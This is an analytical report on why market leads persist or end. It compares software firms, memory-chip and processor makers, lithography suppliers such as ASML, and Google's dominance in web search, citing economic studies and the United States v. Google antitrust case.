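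De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, emphasises that software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to reuse, so a company that uses it well has high fixed costs and a low cost per unit. Fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs at listed American firms between 1979 and 2015, and from 9% to 14% at French firms between 1994 and 2016.

A low cost per unit lets an incumbent hold off a challenger with a better product. Suppose customers value the challenger's product at $2 more than the incumbent's, but the challenger's product costs $10 to make and the incumbent's costs $6. The challenger can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so the incumbent can keep its customers by charging just under $8 and still earn almost $2 on each sale. To win, the challenger would need a product worth over $4 more to customers than the incumbent's.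 De Ridder argues that this ability to undercut rivals discourages other firms from innovating, so it may have made followers' research less effective.

### When the product itself is software

These explanations mostly concern companies that use software to sell something else. Bessen's evidence that software spending raises concentration leaves out technology industries. *The Intangible Divide* (Bessen and Wang, 2024) found that firms invest less in software and research when their rivals invest more, but it also excluded software publishers and other industries that sell such products. Applying these explanations to AI developers therefore means extrapolating from supermarkets, banks and manufacturers.

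According to the diffusion account, leads should last only if rivals learn little from the leader. Walmart can keep its best system to itself, but an AI developer has to let customers, and therefore rivals, use its models. Technical leads should therefore be shorter in AI than in retail, unless rivals find it hard to work out the methods behind a model by using it or by hiring the leader's staff.

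How long firms stay first may change over time, if Olmstead-Rumsey is right. She thinks followers made large advances in the 1990s because computers and the internet were then a new general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can build on. Smaller firms may be better placed to exploit such a technology while it is new, and their opportunities shrink as it matures. If AI follows the same course, frequent changes of leader in its early years would be normal and would be a poor guide to turnover a decade later.

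De Ridder's mechanism is weaker when every serious competitor sells software, because all of them have high fixed costs. It also depends on the cost of serving each customer, and AI models need computing power for every answer. A developer that could serve its models much more cheaply might keep its customers after a rival released a better model. The cheapest supplier may not have the most capable model, so this cost advantage would make leads in sales last longer, but not leads in capability.

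Nuance Communications, which sold speech recognition software, shows how a specialist can lose its position to larger companies. Bessen recounts that Nuance's sales grew by 27% a year for almost a decade and that Apple based Siri on its technology in 2011. Then Apple, Amazon and Google built their own systems and hired away some of Nuance's best people. Amazon now has more than 10,000 engineers working on Alexa, over ten times Nuance's core research staff at its peak. Nuance's revenue in 2019 was about the same as in 2013, and Microsoft bought the company in 2021.

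Bessen presents this as a case of dominant firms blocking a start-up, but Nuance was also an early leader in a kind of AI. It lost its lead after its own customers, who could outspend it, decided to compete. These big companies also had more users and more data with which to improve their systems, so the advantages that protect leaders in Bessen's account worked against the specialist that was ahead.

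The American estimates all end before companies began competing over large language models. Olmstead-Rumsey's patents end in 2017 and Bessen and Wang's data in 2018. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a company's exposure to rivals' inventions by comparing the technology described in its annual report with other firms' patents. More exposed companies tend to lose profits and revenue, but the series covers only 1997 to 2019. It is still unknown whether AI has since made leading firms easier to displace, as computers may have done in the 1990s.

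## Leaders and challengers in semiconductors

The semiconductor industry has had both long and short leads. Samsung was the largest maker of computer memory for about 33 years. In the early market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, at least five firms held first place within about two decades. Like frontier AI, the industry has few leading firms, very expensive development and products that become obsolete within a few years. The lead changed hands for different reasons in memory chips, the manufacture of advanced processors, and lithography.

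### The learning curve

When a factory starts making a new chip, up to 90% of its output may be defective. As engineers fix the causes, that share can fall below 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, a usable chip then costs about a ninth as much as it did at the start.

Economists describe this with a learning curve, on which unit cost falls by a fixed share each time total output to date doubles:

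cost per chip = A × Q^(−n)

Q is the number of chips made so far, A is the cost of the first one, and n sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost per chip by 2^(−n), so the cost falls by 20% when n = 0.32. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 after the first million costs $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and about $1.10 after a billion.

The learning curve is one of the clearest reasons to expect a lead to compound. A firm that has made twice as many chips as its rival has 20% lower costs, so it can charge less, win more orders and learn faster still. It may even sell below its current cost at first, because each chip it makes lowers the cost of later ones.

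However, the cost advantage grows only if the leader's share of sales rises. If the two firms keep selling in a ratio of two to one, the advantage stays at 20%. If the leader takes 80% of all further sales, the ratio of their total outputs approaches four to one and the cost advantage approaches 36%. It exceeds 36% only if the leader wins an even larger share or the follower leaves the market.

### What memory makers learned, and from whom

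Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning by doing in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. They used data on 32 firms' quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits).

They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, all firms receive the same price, and the firm with the largest share must have the lowest costs. Under their main assumption about demand, a firm with 18% of the market has costs 10% below the price, and one with 9% has costs 5% below it. A firm that sold more for some other reason, such as government support, would therefore wrongly appear to have low costs.

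On average, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend in costs unrelated to output, the average was still 18%, but the estimate for 1M chips dropped from 18% to 1%, so the average is more reliable than the estimate for any one generation.

Firms also learned from each other. A chip made by a rival added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of the firm's own chips, and rivals abroad contributed about as much as those at home. Since the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, most of a firm's experience came from other firms' production.

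Learning from rivals greatly reduces the benefit of being ahead. Suppose the leader has made 20% of all chips of one type and a follower has made 10%. If a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as a firm's own, the leader's experience as a share of world output is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44, and the follower's is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.37. The leader has made twice as many chips but has only 19% more experience, so its costs are about 5% lower, rather than the 20% lower they would be if firms learned only from their own production.

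Little of this experience carried over to the next generation of chips. It made a noticeable difference in only two of seven transitions, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven new firms entered successfully and five left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so a firm that was well ahead on one chip could soon be starting the next almost level with its rivals.

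Output may also be a poor measure of how much a firm learns. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that firms improve yields through deliberate effort, not simply by producing more. A follower that spends more on engineering could therefore learn faster than its sales suggest.

### From America to Japan to Korea

American firms dominated the early DRAM market. Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, and half of the 32 firms in Irwin and Klenow's data were American. Japanese firms took the lead in the early 1980s with the 64K chip, and Intel left the business in 1985. By 1988–89, five of the six largest producers of 1M chips were Japanese, and the sixth was Samsung.

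Some observers thought Japanese firms learned faster than American ones. According to one estimate, factories in both countries began making 16K chips in 1978 with yields of about 2%, which by 1982 had risen to 39% in Japan and 26% in America. But Irwin and Klenow found no evidence that Japanese firms learned more from the same amount of production. Other accounts emphasise cooperation. Japan's state-owned telephone company, NTT, gave domestic firms designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips at little cost. Japanese firms also invested heavily in new factories.

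Japan's lead lasted about a decade. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its firms to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as a 25% rise in the firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips. Samsung entered the market in 1983, kept building factories during slumps when its competitors cut back, and became the largest DRAM maker in 1992.

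Production experience can't explain why Samsung then stayed first for so long, because most of it lost its value with each new chip. Money, factories and research staff carried over from one generation to the next. Samsung could use profits from one generation to pay for the next, and price collapses drove out weaker competitors until only three large makers remained in 2013. Samsung's share of sales was mostly somewhat above 40% and did not keep rising, so its lead persisted without clearly compounding.

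### SK Hynix against Samsung

Samsung lost first place to SK Hynix, another Korean firm, in early 2025 because it had fallen behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. SK Hynix had become the main supplier of HBM to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, while Samsung struggled to pass Nvidia's tests.

SK Hynix stayed ahead for only three quarters. Samsung regained first place in the last quarter of 2025 and had 39% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Shaik (2026), *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share*. In the third quarter, SK Hynix grew fastest of the three big makers, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Samsung still led that quarter with 37.8% of revenue, followed by SK Hynix with 28.7% and the American firm Micron with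 20.6%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

These shares are a poor guide to who has the best technology, because price rises drove most of the growth. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% year on year, while the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4%. HBM revenue nearly doubled but became a smaller part of the total, because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. That probably helped Samsung, which makes a lot of ordinary memory.

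The lead in HBM may not last long either. SK Hynix dominated the HBM3E generation, but customers have responded well to Samsung's version of the next generation, HBM4. The research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

Samsung's return to first place hasn't closed the DRAM market to newcomers. The Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

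### How Intel fell behind TSMC

Intel designs processors and makes them in its own factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, manufactures chips that other companies design. Both firms regularly introduce new manufacturing processes that fit more transistors into the same area. Many of these processes are still named in nanometres, but the names no longer match any physical dimension. Intel's 10 nm process, for example, was roughly comparable to TSMC's 7 nm process.

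The table compares the dates when each firm brought roughly equivalent processes into volume production.

| Intel process | TSMC process | Intel | TSMC | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | 16 nm | 2012 | 2015 | Intel, about 3 years |
| 10 nm | 7 nm | 2019 | 2018 | TSMC, about 1 year |
| Intel 4 (originally 7 nm) | 5 nm | 2023 | 2020 | TSMC, about 3 years |
| 18A | N2 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Roughly level |

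The first row refers to transistors with a raised, three-dimensional channel, which both firms introduced with these processes. Within roughly a decade, Intel went from leading by about three years to trailing by a similar margin. The last row overstates Intel's position, because a launch date doesn't reflect how many working chips a process yields or how many customers want it. By most estimates, TSMC's N2 also fits more transistors into a given area.

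Intel attributed the 10 nm delay to attempting too much at once. It had planned the process for around 2016 and aimed to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as before. Its lithography machines had to print some layers in four or more passes, and each pass could introduce more defects. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography can print such layers in fewer passes. TSMC began using it in 2019, but Intel did not use it in volume products until 2023. In 2020, Intel also announced that a manufacturing defect had delayed its 7 nm process.

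TSMC also benefited from the growth of smartphones. Intel had turned down making the processor for the first iPhone, and its former chief executive Paul Otellini later said it had greatly underestimated how many iPhones Apple would sell. Apple became a major TSMC customer in 2014, alongside Nvidia, Qualcomm and eventually AMD, Intel's direct competitor. Their combined orders gave TSMC money for new factories and experience with many different designs. The learning curve suggests that this helped, but the effect is hard to separate from that of Intel's mistakes.

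Intel has been trying to win outside customers since 2021. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for Intel's 18A chip process but didn't name the company. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that the customer will use an improved version, 18A-P. Signing one unnamed customer is progress, but it is little evidence of a recovery.

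Intel's next process, 14A, may not put it ahead either. The company expects it to perform within 5% of TSMC's equivalent, A14. Shilov considers this expected performance disappointing after Intel's earlier projections (*Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*, 2026). Intel has also had trouble judging how much capacity to build. It cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of capacity (James, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

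### Why lithography kept changing leaders

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The first commercial machines, contact aligners, held the mask against the wafer, which could cause damage. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two. Scanning projection aligners and steppers projected an image of the mask onto the wafer, with steppers exposing one small area at a time.

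A new kind of machine brought a new leader four times between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) used this history to study why apparently minor changes had ruined established firms. They collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The table shows the leading firm's share of sales for each kind of machine up to 1986, and how a leader in the previous kind did.

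| Kind of machine | Leading firm | A leader in the previous kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

(Second-generation steppers were still new in 1986, so the last row covers only their early sales.) As in memory chips, a firm could dominate one generation and have little advantage in the next. Leaders in lithography were usually at a disadvantage in the next generation because their experience misled them.

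Henderson and Clark define an architectural innovation as one that changes how a product's parts work together but not the basic ideas behind the parts. A firm that has built the same kind of machine for years organises its teams and problem-solving habits around the old arrangement. It may then see a new machine as a small variation on its own and miss the changes that matter.

In 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners and introduced the first one that could also work as a proximity aligner, which leaves a gap between mask and wafer. The mechanism that sets this gap matters little in a contact aligner, because the mask and wafer touch during exposure. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height, and its precision depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper only slightly modified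 its old mechanism, and customers rarely used the new mode.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed the customers' processing errors, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's much better proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism because they judged the machine by the criteria they used for contact aligners. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

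Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly predicted how the individual components of steppers would improve, but underestimated the combined effect of those improvements. GCA then took the lead with its stepper, but later it too underestimated a rival, dismissing Nikon's machine as a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, it struggled to respond because it organised its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for how the components interacted.

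In nearly every one of these failures, the established firm invested heavily in the next generation but still built an inferior machine. The replacement effect, by which a leader has less reason to invest in something that would make its own product obsolete, therefore doesn't explain them well.

Henderson and Clark acknowledge other causes. Kasper, for instance, had problems with automatic alignment and large-scale manufacturing, and changed its top management several times. The interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which firms had failed, so people may have remembered the reasons for failure as clearer than they were at the time.

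### How ASML became the only supplier of EUV machines

The Dutch firm ASML, founded in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and a smaller equipment maker, entered the stepper market late. It overtook Nikon in the early 2000s. Its newer machines saved time by measuring one wafer while exposing another. It also moved quickly into immersion lithography, which prints finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

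EUV lithography was a much larger change. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best earlier machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine needs a vacuum and extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.

Politics affected which companies could develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began to fund EUV research at American national laboratories. The US government allowed ASML to take part but kept out Nikon and Canon because it worried about Japanese competition. Both worked on EUV separately and eventually gave up.

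The technology took much longer than its developers had planned. ASML delivered research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2019. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped fund the work by buying shares in ASML and contributing to its research, with Intel alone committing about $4 billion. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the firm developing its EUV light source.

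박 and 황 (2026) report in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* that ASML was still the only firm making EUV machines for advanced chips in September 2026. ASML was also working with chipmakers to replace the six-inch masks that the industry has used for decades with twelve-inch ones, which could raise the output of its newest machines by up to 40%. Large-scale production with the new masks is planned for 2033. A challenger would need to match ASML's machine and also fit into a system that ASML's customers are helping to design.

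The most likely challenger to ASML is China, which has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped licensing their export. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, describes Chinese claims of a breakthrough but still sees a large gap with ASML. Analysts quoted in Liu (2026), *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, don't think China's DUV machines, which are an older type, threaten ASML's dominance. The export ban keeps Chinese chipmakers behind, but it also gives them a strong reason to support a domestic supplier.

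ASML's equipment monopoly doesn't give any one chipmaker a lasting lead, because ASML sells to all the major ones outside China. Its newest machines, High-NA EUV, print finer lines than its earlier ones. Ten were running at four customers in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*). Intel already uses them for some layers of its latest PC processors, while TSMC plans to wait until 2030. Intel's early start has not made it the leading manufacturer again.

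### Scoring the five conditions

The table scores each branch against the five conditions for a lasting lead. Lithography has two columns because EUV changed the market so much.

| Condition | Memory chips | Processor manufacturing | Lithography to 1986 | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead raises the leader's own pace | Partly, within a generation | Partly, through orders and experience | No, experience misled leaders | Yes, customers fund and help design the next machine |
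| Copying is slow | No | Yes | Yes, even for former leaders | Yes |
| Switching is costly | No for standard chips, somewhat for HBM | Yes, designs must be adapted | Only until the next kind of machine | Yes, there is no alternative |
| Rivals cannot match the spending | Increasingly, as rivals left | Increasingly | No | Yes, outside China |
| Technology does not change in kind | Mostly | Mostly | No | So far |
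| Length of lead | Samsung, about 33 years | Intel until about 2018, then TSMC | Less than ten years each | ASML, since the first machines |

ASML fits the theory best, since it meets all five conditions and has no direct competitor. The early lithography firms fit it too. Slow copying protected each newcomer from the old leader until the next design change removed the newcomer's advantage.

Samsung fits less well. Its rivals learned quickly from each other and customers could easily switch between standard chips, yet Samsung kept first place for three decades. Heavy spending during slumps seems the best explanation, which would make the fourth condition more important than the others in this market. Sutton's benchmark suggests that luck may also have helped.

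These scores are judgements made after the outcomes were known, so it is easy to find conditions that seem to explain the outcomes. Three branches of one industry are also a very small sample, and they are not independent. ASML supplies the leading firms in memory and processor manufacturing, and Samsung competes in both.

### How the leads ended

A change in technology ended the leader's advantage in each of the four lithography transitions, and the leaders made their losses worse by misjudging the new machines. Something similar happened to Samsung in 2025 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which arranges familiar memory chips in a new way. Samsung was the largest maker of those chips but was slow to get the new arrangement right.

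Challengers' spending did much to end the American and Japanese leads in memory chips. The challengers made essentially the same product as the leaders and, with help from government policy, invested heavily in factories. The American lead also ended partly because Japanese firms shared technology, and the Japanese lead partly because a trade agreement restricted Japanese output.

Intel lost its lead mainly through its own mistakes. It knew EUV was coming, having helped pay for its development, and could buy the same machines as TSMC. But those mistakes were much more damaging because TSMC, strengthened by growing orders, was ready to take the customers Intel disappointed.

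The former leaders had different chances of recovering. Samsung regained first place within a year because it still had its factories, its engineers and enough money to develop the next generation of HBM. Intel was still trying to recover eight years after TSMC passed it, and none of the early lithography leaders regained first place from the firm that displaced it. Anthropic and OpenAI traded first place in 2026, and this looks more like Samsung's case, since both companies could still afford to build the next model after losing the lead.

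## Why Google's lead in web search lasted

Google took first place in web search around 2003 and has kept it since. In the decade before, popular search engines rose and fell within a few years. Google's main challenger has been Microsoft, which had plenty of money and, in 2023, a head start with AI chat, so Google's size alone doesn't explain why its lead lasted.

### Search before and after 2003

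A search engine downloads web pages by following links (crawling), stores them in a searchable index, and ranks the ones that match a query. WebCrawler and Lycos appeared in 1994, and Infoseek and Excite soon followed. AltaVista opened in December 1995 and quickly became a favourite because it covered more pages and returned results faster. The most visited site, Yahoo, was mainly a directory whose staff sorted websites into categories by hand. When the directory had no match, Yahoo showed results it bought from AltaVista, later from Inktomi, and from 2000 from Google.

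Several of these companies paid for prominent placement, as Google did later. In 1996 Yahoo, Excite, Infoseek, Lycos and Magellan each agreed to pay Netscape, which made the leading web browser, $5 million a year to appear in rotation on its search page. Google still overtook all five, but they shared the page, so this is weak evidence of how well an exclusive default would have protected them.

Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages with PageRank, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Older engines relied more on the words in a page, which website owners could easily manipulate. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, point out that PageRank used no information about users, so a new engine could produce good results without having many of them. Google began to learn from its users'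 clicks in 2001 and led the market by 2003. Yahoo helped its rival by showing Google's results to its own visitors until 2004.

By 2009 Google handled about 80% of searches in the United States. By 2020 its share was almost 90%, and about 95% on phones, while Microsoft's Bing had roughly 6%. Worldwide, Google's share has been around 90% for many years.

### What Google learns from its users

If people who search for the same words keep skipping the first result and clicking the third, a search engine can move the third one up. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. Klein and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which this loop leaves one company with the whole market. A small engine with little data has to spend more on each improvement, and the leader can copy any improvement cheaply. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small engine. The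 leader then has less need to innovate.

The feedback loop between usage and search quality weakens as data accumulate, because the millionth search for a popular website does almost nothing to improve the results. More data therefore helps a leader only if enough searches are for unusual things.

Klein and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Human raters then scored results for 493 of the queries without knowing which engine had produced them. The table shows how the effect of more data depended on how common a query was.

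| Queries by popularity | Weekly searches per query | Share of all searches | Quality as data increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levelled off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

The raters thought Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse, while Google's were only slightly worse. Rare queries made up 74% of searches, so they account for most of the overall difference in quality. "Rare" means rare among the users whose searches Cliqz could record. Google, with over 90% of the German market, would have seen many of the same queries far more often. The experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have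 matched Google with Google's data, and Cliqz announced its closure shortly afterwards.

Other studies find that data help search engines. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses records from Yahoo to show that an engine learns faster from its users as a group when it knows more about each of them. Sen (2024) reports an experiment with more than 2.3 million users of a smaller Chinese search engine, which had been using the market leader's data to suggest searches as people typed. Removing those data reduced clicks on the suggestions by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues.

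The benefit looks small for a rival as large as Bing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal records to estimate how often people click the top result for a query that users have already searched for n times:

click rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The estimate of β, the value of data, is 0.0056. The estimate of θ, which sets how quickly returns diminish, is 0.95, close to the value of 1 at which the curve is logarithmic. Each doubling of past searches therefore adds roughly half a percentage point to the click rate, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate rests on strong assumptions and comes only from queries that were new to Bing.

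These findings are consistent if data matter most to very small search engines. A start-up like Cliqz lacks the data to answer most searches well, so the loop helps keep new companies out. Bing already has enough data that having less than Google explains little of the gap between their market shares.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

People may also use Google because it is already on their device, or because they have never seriously tried anything else. *Does it matter which search engine is used?* (2017) studied 64 people in Germany who could use any search engine for a set of tasks. All of them used only Google. Google's results were slightly more relevant than Bing's, but on most measures the difference was not statistically significant.

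Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in the United States in 2024. They recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop or laptop computers, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two months. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and stayed until the end. About 96% of them used Google, and the experiment randomly assigned these Google users to several groups:

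- A control group received unrelated information about bookmarks.
- An active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and received help in setting it.
- A default-change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and received no reminder to change back.
- A switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default.

The table shows how much of each group's searching went to Bing, including people who declined the money.

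| Group | Bing's share while payments lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 1% |
| Active choice | – | 2.5% in the last week |
| Default change | 73% | 40% after four weeks |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% in the last week |

Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect, so most Google users had some reason to stay other than the nuisance of changing the setting. Using Bing for two weeks changed many more minds. Among people who accepted the payment and met its conditions, Bing still had 35% of searches in the last week of the experiment, long after the payments had stopped. In an exit survey of people who chose to stay with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

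The default-change group stayed with Bing in greater numbers, although its members had been paid for only two days. Of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they have.

Many users have only a weak preference for Google. Offering users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%. But even $25 raised it only to 74%, so a substantial minority strongly prefer Google.

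For some participants, the extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of the results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 points, about 12 times as much as Google's data would raise them. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a fall of up to 9 points. If such a large drop in quality has so little effect on which search engine people use, slightly better results from more data are unlikely to win Bing many users.

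Allcott and colleagues then used their model to simulate changes in the American desktop market.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Google shares its click data | 89% |
| Chrome users must choose an engine when they install the browser | 88% |
| Everyone pays attention, knows both engines and can switch freely | 76% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74% |
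| Bing is the default everywhere | 50% |

So Google would probably still be first if people knew both engines well, but Bing's share would more than double. The participants were younger and better educated than the average American, and had signed up to take paid surveys, which may make them unusually willing to switch for money. The experiment also left out phones, where Google's share is higher. The simulations don't account for Bing investing more once it had a quarter of the market, so removing Google's advantages may have a larger long-term effect than they show.

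### United States v. Google

For more than a decade, Google has paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks large sums to make it the default search engine. The US Justice Department sued Google over these payments in 2020, and in *United States v. Google LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. About half of American searches went through placements that Google paid for, and another 20% came from copies of Chrome, Google's own browser, that people had installed themselves.

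Google paid other companies about $26 billion in 2021 to distribute its search engine, almost four times all of its other search-specific costs combined. Apple received the largest share, about $20 billion in 2022.

Judge Amit Mehta concluded that the contracts kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve their results and compete. He also accepted that Google had the best search engine. Microsoft had offered Apple a much larger share of its advertising revenue, but Apple thought Bing was inferior and stayed with Google. Because the payments protected a product that many customers already preferred, their separate effect is hard to measure. Allcott and colleagues think the payments mainly stopped people from finding out what Bing was like.

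The ruling also cites internal Google experiments which suggested that a significant fall in quality would cost it little revenue. That supports the finding that users respond weakly to quality. It also suggests that Google was under less pressure to keep its technical lead, as any leader would be if its users didn't notice small differences in quality.

In September 2025 Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome and possibly its Android phone system. Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* explains that Google may still pay to be the default but may not demand exclusivity. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, at marginal cost. The final judgment of 5 December 2025 set up a six-year framework and limited default contracts to one year, according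 to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

The remedies seem likely to help small engines more than Bing, because shared data are most useful to a company that has very little of its own. Klein and colleagues consider data sharing necessary for competition but not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues' simulations suggest that sharing data would barely change Google's market share, partly because users who never try Bing would not notice that it had improved.

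Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case also want to end the payments, arguing that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it had competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

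### The cost of crawling and indexing the web

A search engine has to crawl and index the web before it can serve its first user, and much of the cost doesn't depend on how many users it has. In 2020 Britain's competition authority reported that Google's index held 500 to 600 billion pages and Microsoft's 100 to 200 billion. The same year, Google estimated that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion on equipment to reproduce Google's search infrastructure.

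Few start-ups could raise that much, and most small search engines buy their results from Google or Microsoft. Neeva, a start-up founded by former Google executives, built its own index but closed its consumer search engine in 2023. Its founders said that persuading people to try a new search engine had been harder than persuading them to pay for one.

Microsoft could afford the cost. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it had invested about $100 billion in search over two decades. High fixed costs help explain why Google has so few serious rivals, but not why Microsoft stayed so far behind after spending so much. Google earns far more from search each year, so it can outbid Microsoft for default placements without making a loss.

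### Chatbots and AI answers

In February 2023, after investing $10 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing. Many commentators expected Bing to take users from Google. Klein and colleagues report that worldwide market shares hardly changed between May 2022 and September 2024. *Market or Markets?* (2024) suggests that defaults may have kept people with Google, or that habits are hard to change.

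Allcott and colleagues' survey suggests that many Google users didn't know what Bing's chat feature was like. A year after its launch, users who later accepted $10 to switch to Bing rated Google's AI chat slightly better than Bing's, but after two weeks with Bing they rated Bing's slightly better.

Chatbots also compete with search engines, but the usual market-share figures largely leave them out. StatCounter, the most common source, counts visits that search engines send to websites. If people moved a fifth of their searches on every search engine to ChatGPT, Google's share would still be about 90%, because every engine would lose the same proportion of its traffic. Google's own AI answers make the figures harder to interpret, because people who read an answer on Google's page may not click through to any website.

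Direct evidence on the number of searches is mixed. Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before, and said people were turning to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Its search advertising revenue grew 15% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Chatbots may therefore have taken some searches Google would otherwise have gained, without yet shrinking its business.

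*How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the rise of AI as one of the biggest factors in the case. Judge Mehta thought well-funded AI products now threatened traditional search, which made him more cautious about drastic remedies. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if the milder measures fail to restore competition.

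### Distribution and technology

Search meets the five conditions for a lasting lead only in part.

| Condition | Does search meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lead raises the leader's own pace | Partly. Clicks improve results for rare queries, with diminishing returns |
| Copying is slow | Partly. Small engines can match Google on popular queries but not on rare ones |
| Switching is costly | Not in effort, but inattention and unfamiliarity have a similar effect |
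| Rivals cannot match the spending | Yes for start-ups, no for Microsoft |
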